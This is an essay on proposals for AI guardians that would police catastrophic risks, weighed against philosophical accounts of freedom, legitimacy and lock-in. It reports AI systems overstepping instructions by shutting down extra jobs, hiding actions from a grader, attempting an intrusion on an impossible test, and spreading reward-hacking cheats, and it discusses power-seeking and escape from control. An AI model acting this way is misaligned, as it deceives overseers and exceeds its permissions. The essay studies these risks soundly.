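Some invented numbers show how difficult that choice is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the laboratory has a weapon and a 10% chance that somebody would use it, killing 50 million people. Leaving the laboratory alone then means one million expected deaths. If an attack has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million, attacking means two million expected deaths, so waiting is better. If the chance of war is only 0.5%, attacking means 500,000 expected deaths and is the better choice. The answer depends on how a few frightened generals would react, which the guardian couldn't predict from expertise in virology.

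Goertzel accepts that installing a Nanny would require something like a world government. Either one party would impose it without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more closely than they do now. He expects cooperation to become easier as leaders recognise the danger. A government might instead respond by building its own guardian. The world would then have several armed AIs and would still face the problem that Yudkowsky wanted the Sysop to solve.

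### Why anyone would want one

The case for a guardian is strongest if Bostrom is right that a recipe for mass destruction could spread within days. Legislatures and courts can't act that fast, and Goertzel thinks regulators already lag behind technology. A guardian could also apply the same rule everywhere, whereas human inspectors may overlook a laboratory because its owner is rich or a powerful ally.

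An AI guardian would also need far fewer people with access to private information. Bostrom's monitoring scheme could require hundreds of thousands of officers, any of whom might take a bribe or spy on a former partner. A guardian could in principle examine a billion conversations, act on one and never reveal the rest to anyone. If its rules were as narrow as the Sysop's, most people might hardly notice it.

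Yudkowsky argues that humans tend to abuse power because of the way they evolved, and that an AI need not share this weakness. Goertzel likewise regards corruption by power as a fact about human psychology, not about intelligent systems in general. This is plausible, since an AI has no family to enrich and need not enjoy being obeyed, but it might still seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Goertzel replies that this applies mainly to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, which the Nanny would not have. Rost, however, cites a proof by Turner and colleagues that in certain kinds of environment the best strategies tend to acquire and keep power, whether or not there are rivals. Goertzel would also have the Nanny prevent technologies that threaten its work, so it would defend its position because its makers had instructed it to.

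Goertzel argues that the alternatives to the Nanny are worse, but he doesn't claim that it would be safe. He calls the idea odious and compares it to government, which he also dislikes but considers necessary. He imagines somebody discovering a fatal flaw after the launch and responds only with "Oops." His argument is weaker if vaccines, better laboratories or ordinary policing can remove enough of the danger.

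### Problems peculiar to a guardian

Somebody has to define the forbidden acts, and even a short rule can cover many of them. Goertzel's ban on technologies that threaten the Nanny's work might include stronger encryption, clothing that confuses cameras, or a political movement's software for organising a strike against the Nanny's robots. The ban also conflicts with the planned handover to a more intelligent successor, because researchers can't prepare that successor without developing the technology most likely to threaten the Nanny.

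A clear instruction doesn't guarantee a precise response. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a case in which somebody asked an Anthropic model to end one evaluation job and it shut down others as well. For an AI guardian, the equivalent might be closing every laboratory in a city because one of them looked suspicious. Nearly all the severe incidents with the Anthropic model involved earlier internal versions.

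A single guardian could also repeat the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 1,000 inspectors each check one laboratory, and each independently has a 1% chance of mistaking a harmless vaccine ingredient for a weapon. On average they wrongly close ten laboratories, and the chance that they close all 1,000 is practically zero. If a single guardian makes the same judgement for every laboratory, there is a 99% chance that it closes none and a 1% chance that it closes them all. The average is still ten, but one mistake by the guardian could stop vaccine production worldwide. Engineers would have to correct the guardian only once, though, if it allowed them to.

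A guardian would be a very valuable target. Goertzel considers whether its developers might secretly program it to obey them. He argues that they would have good reason not to, because others who suspected them of this might torture them for the password. He also recommends an open, international and democratic development process. Openness could expose a hidden command, but it would also help outsiders look for weaknesses.

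Those weaknesses are still common. Testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025. The time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is a large improvement, but a guardian might have to withstand hostile governments for 200 years.

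### Whether current models are reliable enough

In autumn 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate from very low to low for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. These models also had the strongest overall cybersecurity abilities of any Anthropic had released, so the company became less sure of its models' behaviour as they became able to do more damage.

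Good test results may also be misleading, because a model that can recognize a test might behave well only during tests. IST reports that in one training episode, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader, but left this out of its written reasoning.

Even tests conducted honestly can't easily establish the reliability that a guardian would need. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 of a set of independent tests. The same model, making 10,000 enforcement decisions a day, would make about 30 serious mistakes. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence would take about three million tests without a failure. Those tests would also have to resemble real emergencies so closely that the model couldn't tell the difference.

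AI models can misbehave when given an impossible task. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that the institute's staff had accidentally made unsolvable. A model being tested tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. A guardian would also receive impossible tasks, such as proving that a country has no hidden laboratories.

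Rost suggests that having several AIs check each other might remedy the single point of failure, but one AI's cheating could then spread to the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to write programs that would be tested, but one of the tests was faulty. They could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade, though they could also report the fault. Among agents using one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% when the team's shared record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

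Detection did not reliably deter cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the rejected work still cheated. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating unless the system had already accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

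A guardian would probably consist of many agents reading each other's files. If one of them recorded a laboratory as inspected without checking it, and the system accepted the record, others might do the same. Vaid studied only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so Vaid's percentages may not apply to inspections. Cheating also did not always carry over to new work. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all of them followed the rules.

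Behavior also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Good results in one setting are therefore weak evidence about another, and nobody has tested any model as an enforcer against people trying to deceive it. For now, the evidence could support letting AI advise inspectors or briefly hold a suspicious order until a person reviews it, but not giving it powers that nobody can overrule.

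## Freedom, paternalism and legitimate authority

Even if an AI guardian never cheated on an inspection and never mistook a vaccine for a weapon, people could still object to living under it, much as they might object to a police force that made no mistakes but answered to nobody. Philosophers have argued about such objections for centuries, mostly with kings, slave owners and parliaments in mind.

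### Protecting others and protecting people from themselves

The usual starting point is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill writes that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Under his harm principle, society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others. Their own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but never to coerce them.

Harm to others can justify interference, but does not always do so. Someone who wins a job harms the other applicants, for example, but Mill thinks society should not interfere. He accepts that governments may stop crimes before they happen, but thinks they could abuse this power far more easily than the power to punish, because almost anything people do could make some crime easier. Studying virology could, and so could sending private messages.

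Mill's example of acceptable prevention is the sale of poisons. He would not ban them, because they have useful purposes, and he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because this would make them expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred a register in which the seller would record the time, the buyer's name and address, the exact amount and the stated purpose, perhaps in front of a witness. This would leave evidence against a murderer with almost no burden on honest buyers. The records that DNA suppliers keep serve the same purpose. Refusing an order goes further than Mill's register, but a poisoner rarely kills more than a few people, and a register does little to stop an attacker who doesn't mind getting caught.

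Mill also thought society should be much more cautious about punishing people for failing to prevent harm than for causing it. But he accepted some duties to act in clear and grave cases, such as giving evidence in court or saving a life. This supports a duty for chatbot companies to report known threats more than a duty to search for them.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes that they will benefit. Stopping a would-be mass murderer is meant to protect others, so most protective oversight is not paternalistic towards the people it is meant to catch.

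It can still be paternalistic towards everyone else. Suppose a country votes against scanning all private messages, knowing that this slightly raises the risk of an attack, and an AI guardian scans them anyway for the country's own good. All three conditions then hold for a whole people instead of a single person.

How objectionable this is depends partly on why the country voted as it did. A "weak" paternalist, in Dworkin's terms, would correct people's mistakes about how to achieve their own ends, and so might overrule voters who wanted safety but underestimated the danger. Only a "strong" paternalist would overrule voters who understood the danger and cared more about privacy. Mill would overrule neither group. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, Mill would let a passer-by seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall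 into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. A guardian that followed this rule would publish its evidence before the vote and then respect the result.

But the members of a people, unlike a single person, can disagree about which risks to take. If 60% vote against scanning, the other 40% face a risk they voted to avoid, and so do children and foreigners, who had no vote. Protecting them from the majority's choice is not paternalism. A pandemic would cross borders, so neighbouring countries might be justified in interfering even under the harm principle. The charge of paternalism is weaker against protection from catastrophic risks than against seat-belt laws, but it still has some force, because nearly every public decision exposes somebody to a risk they would have refused. If that were enough to justify overruling a vote, a guardian could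 also set speed limits and hospital budgets, leaving voters little to decide.

Mill made an exception for "barbarians". He thought a despot could legitimately rule them in order to improve them, an argument that helped to excuse colonial rule. Defenders of a guardian might make a similar argument, that humanity as a whole is too immature for its technology. But Mill said the exception ends once people can improve through free discussion, which he thought all the nations he was concerned with had long been able to do. The exception is also clearly flawed because it lets the despot decide when the subjects have matured.

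### Whether a kind overseer makes people unfree

Mill was mainly concerned with what rulers do. Republican thinkers, in a tradition that goes back to defenders of the Roman Republic, also object to what rulers could do if they wanted to. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit, 2019) illustrates this with the American colonies. In 1766 the British parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, but declared that it had full power to make laws for them. The colonists were still furious, because they now depended on parliament's goodwill.

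In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to a superintelligent AI that was friendly to humans. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs the argument, which comes down to this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nothing dominates them, which means that nothing can interfere in their choices without their control.
3. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices without their control.
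4. It would therefore dominate them, however kindly it behaved.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow considers several ways of avoiding the conclusion. The AI might ask people what they wanted and listen to the answer, but they could not remove it if it stopped listening, whereas citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort. Designers might instead make the AI incapable of acting against human interests, but Sparrow doubts that such a machine would be an agent or genuinely intelligent. This is one of his weaker points. The philosopher Morgan Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent.

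In his main reply, Luck argues that Sparrow's reasoning implies people should hope God does not exist, because a perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere at will and humans could not remove God from power. Anyone who finds that absurd has to reject one of the premises. Luck rejects the first, that people should want complete freedom. He thinks they should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons.

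Luck imagines a distant future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one version, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people in it. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that to care for children properly, parents need some power that the children cannot control.

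The story shows that people should not want to be in a position where no one can stop them. But the AI protects the aliens from humans, which Mill would allow, and a court or an elected government could in principle do the same. The AI's uncontrolled power looks necessary only because Luck wrote everyone who might have controlled it as corrupt. Parents' authority ends when their children grow up, and a court can remove children from a cruel home before then. Luck also accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are.

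Luck concludes only that domination might be acceptable if the dominator were the right kind of agent, and he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be. People would have to judge this before they gave it power. If they were wrong, they could not take the power back, which is what worried Sparrow.

The second premise faces a different challenge. In a review of Pettit's book *On the People's Terms*, David Estlund (2014) compares domination to vulnerability to a deadly disease, where the vulnerability is bad only because the disease is. If domination is bad only because interference is, then a guardian with a tiny chance of abusing its power would take away very little freedom, and people could weigh that loss against the lives the guardian saved. Estlund allows that domination may also be wrong because it gives moral equals an unequal status. Some people might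 mind unequal status less with a machine than with a king, since a machine need not look down on anyone.

Pettit would not accept rule by a good machine either. He argues that even truly virtuous rulers dominate, since power or a moment of weakness could corrupt them. He concedes that this argument would not apply to rulers who could not lose their virtue, but he dismisses such rulers as fantastical. They may be less fantastical if the ruler is an AI with fixed goals rather than a human. Pettit also briefly considers rule by a robot that has no will of its own and does everything citizens might wish. He objects that no robot could keep the law up to date as technology, culture and people's ideas of their own interests changed. Better AI might prove him wrong about that, but it would not answer his other objection, that unless later generations can decide whether to keep the robot, they are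 subject to the will of the people who installed it.

### What kind of control would be enough

Pettit thinks one person can have power over another without dominating them. Suppose you spend too much on impulsive weekends abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell them to return it only at a week's notice. If you beg for it one Friday and your friend refuses, they interfere with your plans but do not dominate you, because you set the terms.

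Nobody can set the terms of a state alone, so Pettit instead proposes a system of influence that is equally open to everyone and pushes the state in directions everyone can accept. People will still disagree about particular laws, but they can agree that considerations such as safety, privacy and fairness are relevant, even if they weigh these differently.

He proposes a "tough-luck test" of whether the control is strong enough. People on the losing side of a decision should be able to regard it as bad luck, like a natural accident, rather than resent it as the act of a hostile will. A biologist whose harmless DNA order is delayed because it resembles a virus could see the delay as bad luck if the same rule applied to everyone and she could challenge it. She would have good reason to resent the delay if the screening service had flagged her because its owner disliked her research.

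Pettit argues that even a committee that always decided on grounds everybody accepts as relevant would dominate people if nothing forced it to decide that way. To force it, he would rely on competitive elections, independent auditors, courts, a free press, public protest and a constitution that is hard to amend.

*Democratic control* (2013) adds that people's influence must be individualised (each person has a share in it), unconditioned (it does not depend on the goodwill of those in power) and efficacious (it works). People would not have this kind of influence over Goertzel's AI Nanny, because they would affect it only through its own forecast of their opinions.

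Estlund sees a gap in Pettit's theory, which he calls the problem of the wrong controller. We may control a democratic state together, but I hardly control it myself. If a million other people each vote yes or no by tossing a coin, the chance of an exact tie, which my vote would break, is about one in 1,250. If each of them instead has a 51% chance of voting yes, a tie will practically never happen. In the passport example, by contrast, one person decides everything.

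Estlund mentions a partial answer from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. When everybody has an equal right to take part, rule by the whole group does not place any one person above another. That seems right, and an equal share may be the most anyone can have in a large society. But that limit also suggests that elections are not enough. A hearing where she can explain herself is worth far more to the biologist with the delayed order than one vote among a million.

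### Who may authorise protection

The simplest authorisation is consent. Someone who asks a bank to block unusual payments has no grounds to complain when it does. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise an AI to hold them to their own long-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce those goals for them. Some of its authors work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

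Few people have consented to their governments in this way. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued that people can consent tacitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a board meeting where the chair proposes a date and nobody objects. According to the philosopher A. John Simmons, silence counts as consent only if everyone understands that it does, it is clear how to object, and objecting is not difficult and does not have very bad consequences. A chatbot's terms of service probably fail this standard for many users, who click "accept" without reading them.

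David Hume, writing in the eighteenth century, denied that staying in a country amounts to consent. He compared a citizen to someone whom others have carried onto a ship against his will and who can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into a stormy sea. With a worldwide guardian, there would not even be another ship. (It doesn't follow that consent under pressure is always worthless. Soldiers who surrender to save their lives still have to keep their word, so people who accepted a guardian out of fear of a pandemic might be bound by their agreement.)

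Whether silence counts as consent also depends on who is asking. In the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer's version of the board meeting example, a window washer swings in and makes the chair's proposal. The board's silence would not bind it, because the window washer has no standing to propose a date. A company that announced it was launching a guardian, and took the absence of protest as permission, would likewise lack standing.

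Even enthusiastic consent does not justify every arrangement. Mill held that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because that one free choice would destroy all his later ones, and freedom does not include being "free not to be free". He doubted that any agreement, except those about money, should leave people with no way out. A people that unanimously installed a guardian it could never remove would be making such a contract, and would also bind descendants who never agreed to it.

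Unanimous consent is impossible in practice, so most accounts rely on something else. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends the "service conception", on which someone has authority over you if you will act better on the reasons you already have by following their directions than by using your own judgement. Their directions then replace your own weighing of those reasons. For example, if a screening service with this authority tells a technician not to ship a piece of DNA, the technician should follow the instruction rather than weigh it against other considerations, such as a friendly email from the customer.

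Raz adds a second condition, that getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself. A perfect matchmaker might choose better spouses than people do, but this would give the matchmaker no authority over whom they marry.

Raz's view supports much protective oversight. Almost everyone has reason to avoid helping to start a pandemic, and few people can recognise a dangerous genetic sequence. A virologist who knows more than the screening software may have less reason to follow it, but the screening would not stop a dangerous insider if everyone confident in their own expertise could ignore it. Raz's second condition also suggests a limit to this authority. An AI may be better than any parliament at estimating how many attacks a surveillance law would prevent, but a people should arguably decide for itself how much privacy to give up for that protection, even if it sometimes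 decides badly.

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what the government should do, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he writes, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks expertise can justify political authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. College graduates as a group, for example, might have biases that outweigh their knowledge, so reasonable citizens could refuse to let them rule.

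In his reply to Estlund (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that "because I know best", if true, seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, arguing that citizens have a right to competent government, that universal suffrage violates this right, and that only people with enough political competence should vote. He admits that his system conflicts with a requirement like Estlund's, but thinks the system is less unjust than letting everyone vote.

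If people have a right to competent rule, it might one day count in favour of an AI guardian, but for now it counts against one, because no existing model has shown the reliability the job would need. A deeper difficulty is that people who cannot assess a virology experiment would have to decide which AI to trust to assess it. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is supposed to make up for other people's unreliable judgement, so it fails if the policy of obeying the expert raises very similar problems. People can check a weather forecaster's record every morning, but a guardian against rare catastrophes might work for decades without producing a record anybody could check.

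Raz and Estlund disagree less about screening than they seem to, because Raz explains why a technician should normally follow a good screening service, while Estlund explains why the service may not appoint itself. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test does not capture when democratic authority is legitimate. Having specialists run the screening under a law that a legislature can change would largely satisfy both philosophers.

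### Whether constraints in AI coerce the people who use it

A chatbot that refuses a request may restrict what the user can do, even though it gives the user no order. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether the people affected by an AI's built-in rules should therefore decide what those rules are, or whether experts in ethics should.

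One argument for letting people decide is that large groups can be more accurate than individuals. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is right just 2% of the time. Real voters are also never fully independent, because they read the same news. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could vote among themselves and gain the same advantage.

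They spend more time on the argument from coercion. To show that it justifies democratic decisions, its supporters would have to establish four claims:

1. An AI's built-in rules can coerce its users.
2. Without further justification, this coercion would be wrong.
3. A democratic decision would justify it.
4. Leaving the rules to experts could not prevent or justify it.

The first claim depends on what alternatives people have. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat. If its owner can use another assistant or walk to the butcher, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket's refusal to sell meat. If everybody has to shop through that assistant, the refusal is coercive, but the people who chose the assistant's rules are doing the coercing and the AI is only their instrument. The fact that people choose a machine's rules also weakens the idea that rule by a machine would be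 less insulting than rule by a king.

The second claim rests on moral disagreement. Designers don't know for certain which rules are right, so they can't point to proof and need some other justification for imposing them. A possible difficulty is that people this uncertain about morality should perhaps also be uncertain that coercion is wrong, although they could reasonably be surer of that than of most other things.

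One problem with the third claim is that every vote needs its own rules, such as who may take part, and some people may reasonably reject those too. People who disagree deeply may also agree on so little that the shared rules would hardly restrain an AI.

Against the fourth claim, experts could handle moral uncertainty by multiplying how good or bad a choice is under each moral view by the probability that the view is correct, then adding the results. Suppose experts are 70% sure that refusing a certain biology question is a wrong worth −10, and 30% sure that it does good worth 50. The total is −7 + 15 = 8, so the AI should refuse. But people disagree about exactly these probabilities and values, and a user who rejects them may not accept the result. Experts could also avoid coercion by making sure that people can choose among AIs with different rules.

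Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient on their own. They favour combining the two, with safeguards to keep any one AI from becoming unavoidable.

That safeguard works well for meat but badly for weapons. If someone who wants to build a pandemic virus can take a refused question to another chatbot, or a refused order to another DNA supplier, the refusal doesn't coerce them, but it won't stop them if they are determined. Protection against catastrophic misuse works only when there is no easy way around it, which also makes it coercive. A company can therefore justify a refusal fairly easily while its customers have alternatives, but its private decision is not enough to justify a refusal that applies everywhere, as it would under a law that bound every DNA supplier.

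### Four tests of legitimacy

These arguments suggest four tests for any system that restricts people to protect others. People should be able to find out the rules in advance, since they cannot follow or control rules they cannot see. Those who enforce the rules should give reasons that the people affected can recognise as relevant. Somebody independent should hear appeals, because a vote does little to help one person whom the system has wrongly flagged. The people as a whole should be able to end the arrangement, since otherwise it is close to Mill's slave contract. To be worth having, a system that passes all four tests would also have to work, as Raz's account requires.

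The tests should be stricter for harsher measures. A person is owed less when a chatbot wrongly refuses to answer their question than when police break down their door by mistake.

| Practice | Public rules | Reasons given | Appeal | Power to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA supplier refuses an order | Mostly, though the list of sequences may be secret | Usually possible | To the supplier's own specialist | Yes |
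| Chatbot company refuses a request or bans a user | In outline | In general terms | To the company, against a ban | Users can leave |
| Chatbot company reports a user to the police | In outline | To the police, not necessarily to the user | None described by OpenAI | Only by new law |
| Intelligence agency searches messages | Partly | To overseers, mostly in secret | Rarely, since few people know | Yes, but slowly |
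| AI guardian that nobody can overrule | Possible | Possible | Only to the guardian | No |

**The DNA supplier** comes closest to passing, since customers can explain themselves and elected politicians can change the rules. The secret list is harder to defend, but an independent panel with access to it could review disputed matches. The supplier passes less easily when it also reports a flagged order to the FBI, because the customer may eventually receive the DNA but never find out what happened to the report.

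**The chatbot company's** ordinary refusals pass the test of legitimate authority, mainly because people can use another product. Bans are more serious, but OpenAI lets users appeal them. Referrals to the police fail the test because a report stands even if the user stops using the product, the full criteria for referral are not public, and no legislature chose the threshold. A law could set the standard for referrals, require the police to tell people afterwards when a report led nowhere, and give them somewhere to complain. Telling users beforehand could warn an attacker.

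**The intelligence agency** passes the revocation test but does poorly on the others. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records and let Section 702 expire, although collection under it continues for now. People whose messages an agent reads usually never learn of it, so they cannot appeal. Others would have to object on their behalf, such as a lawyer who argues against the government in the surveillance court, or an oversight board with more than one member. Secrecy can be a good reason to delay an explanation for years, but it is a much weaker reason for never giving one to somebody who turned out to be harmless.

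**The AI guardian** fails if nobody can overrule it, however well it behaves. It might do better than any government on the first two tests, since it could publish clear rules and explain each decision to everyone affected. But Yudkowsky's Sysop would judge complaints about itself, and Goertzel's Nanny would hand its power to another AI, with no vote on either arrangement. Rost's limited authority passes the test of revocation in principle, provided people can still refuse to renew its mandate. It still falls short on appeals, because Rost doubts people could effectively contest the decisions of something so much more intelligent than they are. A second AI might help them prepare their case, but a human court would have to understand the argument.

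## Lock-in and dependence

A right to end a protective system is worth little unless people have the power to switch it off and the competence to manage without it. Lock-in means they lack the power, for example because a dictator refuses to give up a surveillance network that the country could easily do without. Dependence means they lack the competence, so a parliament might be free to close an automated service for screening DNA orders when nobody outside the service can still recognise a dangerous sequence. If the dependence lasts, the result is much the same as lock-in, because nobody will dare to switch the system off.

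### How tyrannies have ended

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) asks whether that was luck. In excerpts posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that Hitler ruled for less than 13 years before Germany lost the war. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives. If such regimes are bound to be short-lived, they hardly threaten humanity's long-term future, but if these fell by accident, a later one might learn from their mistakes and last longer.

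Caplan thinks succession is the main obstacle to a lasting dictatorship. Every dictator dies, and the next one may not believe in the cause. A regime could shield its future leaders from foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind freer countries. If it lets them learn from abroad, some may lose their faith. He therefore sees great danger in technology that helps solve the succession problem, and in movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer countries for the regime to fall behind.

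Rulers also depend on other people while they are alive. In Romania in December 1989, crowds filled the streets, the army changed sides within days, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government collapsed. Unarmed people rarely overthrow a government unless enough soldiers and officials defect.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the mental work humans can, could weaken all these limits. A computer can copy a file exactly and repair errors in it, so a regime could preserve a description of its goals indefinitely. Later rulers can reinterpret a written constitution, so the regime could also store an AI that understood the goals and consult it about every new question. Copies of that AI could do the work of ministers, soldiers and police, and if one copy drifted from its goals, the others could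 restore it from storage. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if no serious rival remained.

| How regimes have ended | What AI could change | What would still have to work |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | A stored AI takes over from a mortal ruler, or vets the heirs | The AI must really have the ruler's goals |
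| Defection | Machines replace soldiers and officials | The machines must obey, and outsiders must not hack them |
| Revolt | Surveillance finds the organisers early | The police must pick out the right people among many false positives |
| Defeat by another country | One government rules everywhere or has an overwhelming lead | No rival may catch up |

If an illegal order has to pass through 1,000 officials, each with an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that none of them does is about 0.004%. A thousand copies of one AI would probably all behave alike, so they might be no more likely to leak the order than one loyal official. Copies trained to refuse illegal orders could also all refuse, which would protect people better than any army has. But somebody would have to train them that way and prevent later rulers from retraining them.

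*AGI and Lock-in* addresses what would be technically possible, not how likely it is. It also assumes that people can give an AI lasting goals, which developers cannot yet do reliably. An AI that cheats on impossible tasks would be too unreliable to sustain a thousand-year tyranny or to serve as a guardian. Holden Karnofsky had earlier listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his own argument that this century could shape the very long-term future, in *Weak point in "most important century"* on his blog, Cold Takes. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy", though he had linked to informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. Even a tyranny that lasted two hundred years, rather than a million, would be a disaster for the people living under it.

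### Binding the next AI

No AI guardian would remain the same machine for two centuries. The guardian would probably help design its own replacements, so any off switch in the first version would have to survive many redesigns.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar problem between countries, namely how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use very powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. One option is to build AI systems that refuse to help with such an attack. For this to last, each system would also have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same guarantee. In principle, passing a guarantee from each system to its successor could also protect people's ability to switch a guardian off.

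The chain would have to be extremely reliable. If each new generation had a 99% chance of keeping the guarantee, the guarantee would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations. At 99.9%, it would have a 90% chance. It could help if AIs checked each other's work, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest. If three independent copies checked every handover, each with a 99% success rate, and the majority prevailed, the guarantee would have a 97% chance of surviving all 100 generations. But copies of the same AI are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

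Patell and Guest call the technique extremely challenging, since developers can't yet make even one model refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. It would also be dangerous if it worked, because the chain would deliberately suppress people's ability to change an AI's goals, which is an important protection against accidents. A developer could also use the same method to lock in a tyrant's principles instead of respect for other countries. A guarantee that preserved only the off switch and left people free to change everything else would be less dangerous, but it would still have to specify who may use the switch.

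Outsiders would also struggle to check such a guarantee. Rival governments would need to know how the known American systems behaved and that no secret ones existed. Citizens would face the same difficulty if their government announced that it had switched off a surveillance system.

### How much risk of capture is acceptable

Suppose that protective oversight would cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, but would add a yearly risk *c* that somebody captures the system permanently. The captor might be the operator, a government or the AI itself. If capture and catastrophe are equally bad, the system is worth having only if

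0.1% + *c* < 1%

so *c* has to stay below 0.9%. If capture is *k* times as bad as a catastrophe, the condition becomes 0.1% + *kc* < 1%, or

*c* < 0.9% / *k*

| How bad capture is, compared with a catastrophe | Highest acceptable yearly risk of capture |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as bad | 9% |
| Half as bad | 1.8% |
| Equally bad | 0.9% |
| Twice as bad | 0.45% |
| Ten times as bad | 0.09% |
| A hundred times as bad | 0.009% |

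The right value of *k* depends partly on the catastrophe. If a pandemic killed 15% of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the survivors could probably rebuild within a few generations, while a permanent tyranny would harm every later generation. Capture might then be many times worse. If the catastrophe were human extinction, capture could easily be the lesser evil, because people would still be alive and the capture might turn out not to be permanent. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about whether to build the system.

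Only captures that people cannot undo count towards *c*. If people could reverse half of all captures before these did much harm, the acceptable rate would double. A society with a working off switch can therefore accept more protection than one without.

Nobody has a good estimate of *c*. Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's guess that there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. Spread evenly, this is about 0.005% a year. If *c* were that low, the invented system would be worthwhile unless capture were more than about 175 times as bad as a catastrophe. But Caplan's guess is for the world as he expects it to develop, not for one that has built a global monitoring system. He also warns that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could be helping to bring about something worse.

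The calculation changes again if the original danger passes. Suppose that better vaccines and other defences end the risk of catastrophe after 20 years, that *c* is 0.3% a year for as long as the system runs, and that the two outcomes are equally bad.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe or capture within a century |
|---|---|
| No oversight | 18% |
| Oversight for 20 years, then none | 8% |
| Oversight for the whole century | 27% |

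In this example, the system is worth running for 20 years but not for 100, so whether to build it depends heavily on whether anyone will be able to stop it.

### Whether people lose their skills

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on dependence, because doctors already use AI to look for things that most patients don't have. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. According to ICT&health's *AI "assistance" during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills*, every doctor involved had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 examinations done before the centres introduced AI with 648 done afterwards, all without AI's help. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Romańczyk told Rogelberg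 (2025) that the result was a surprise, and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

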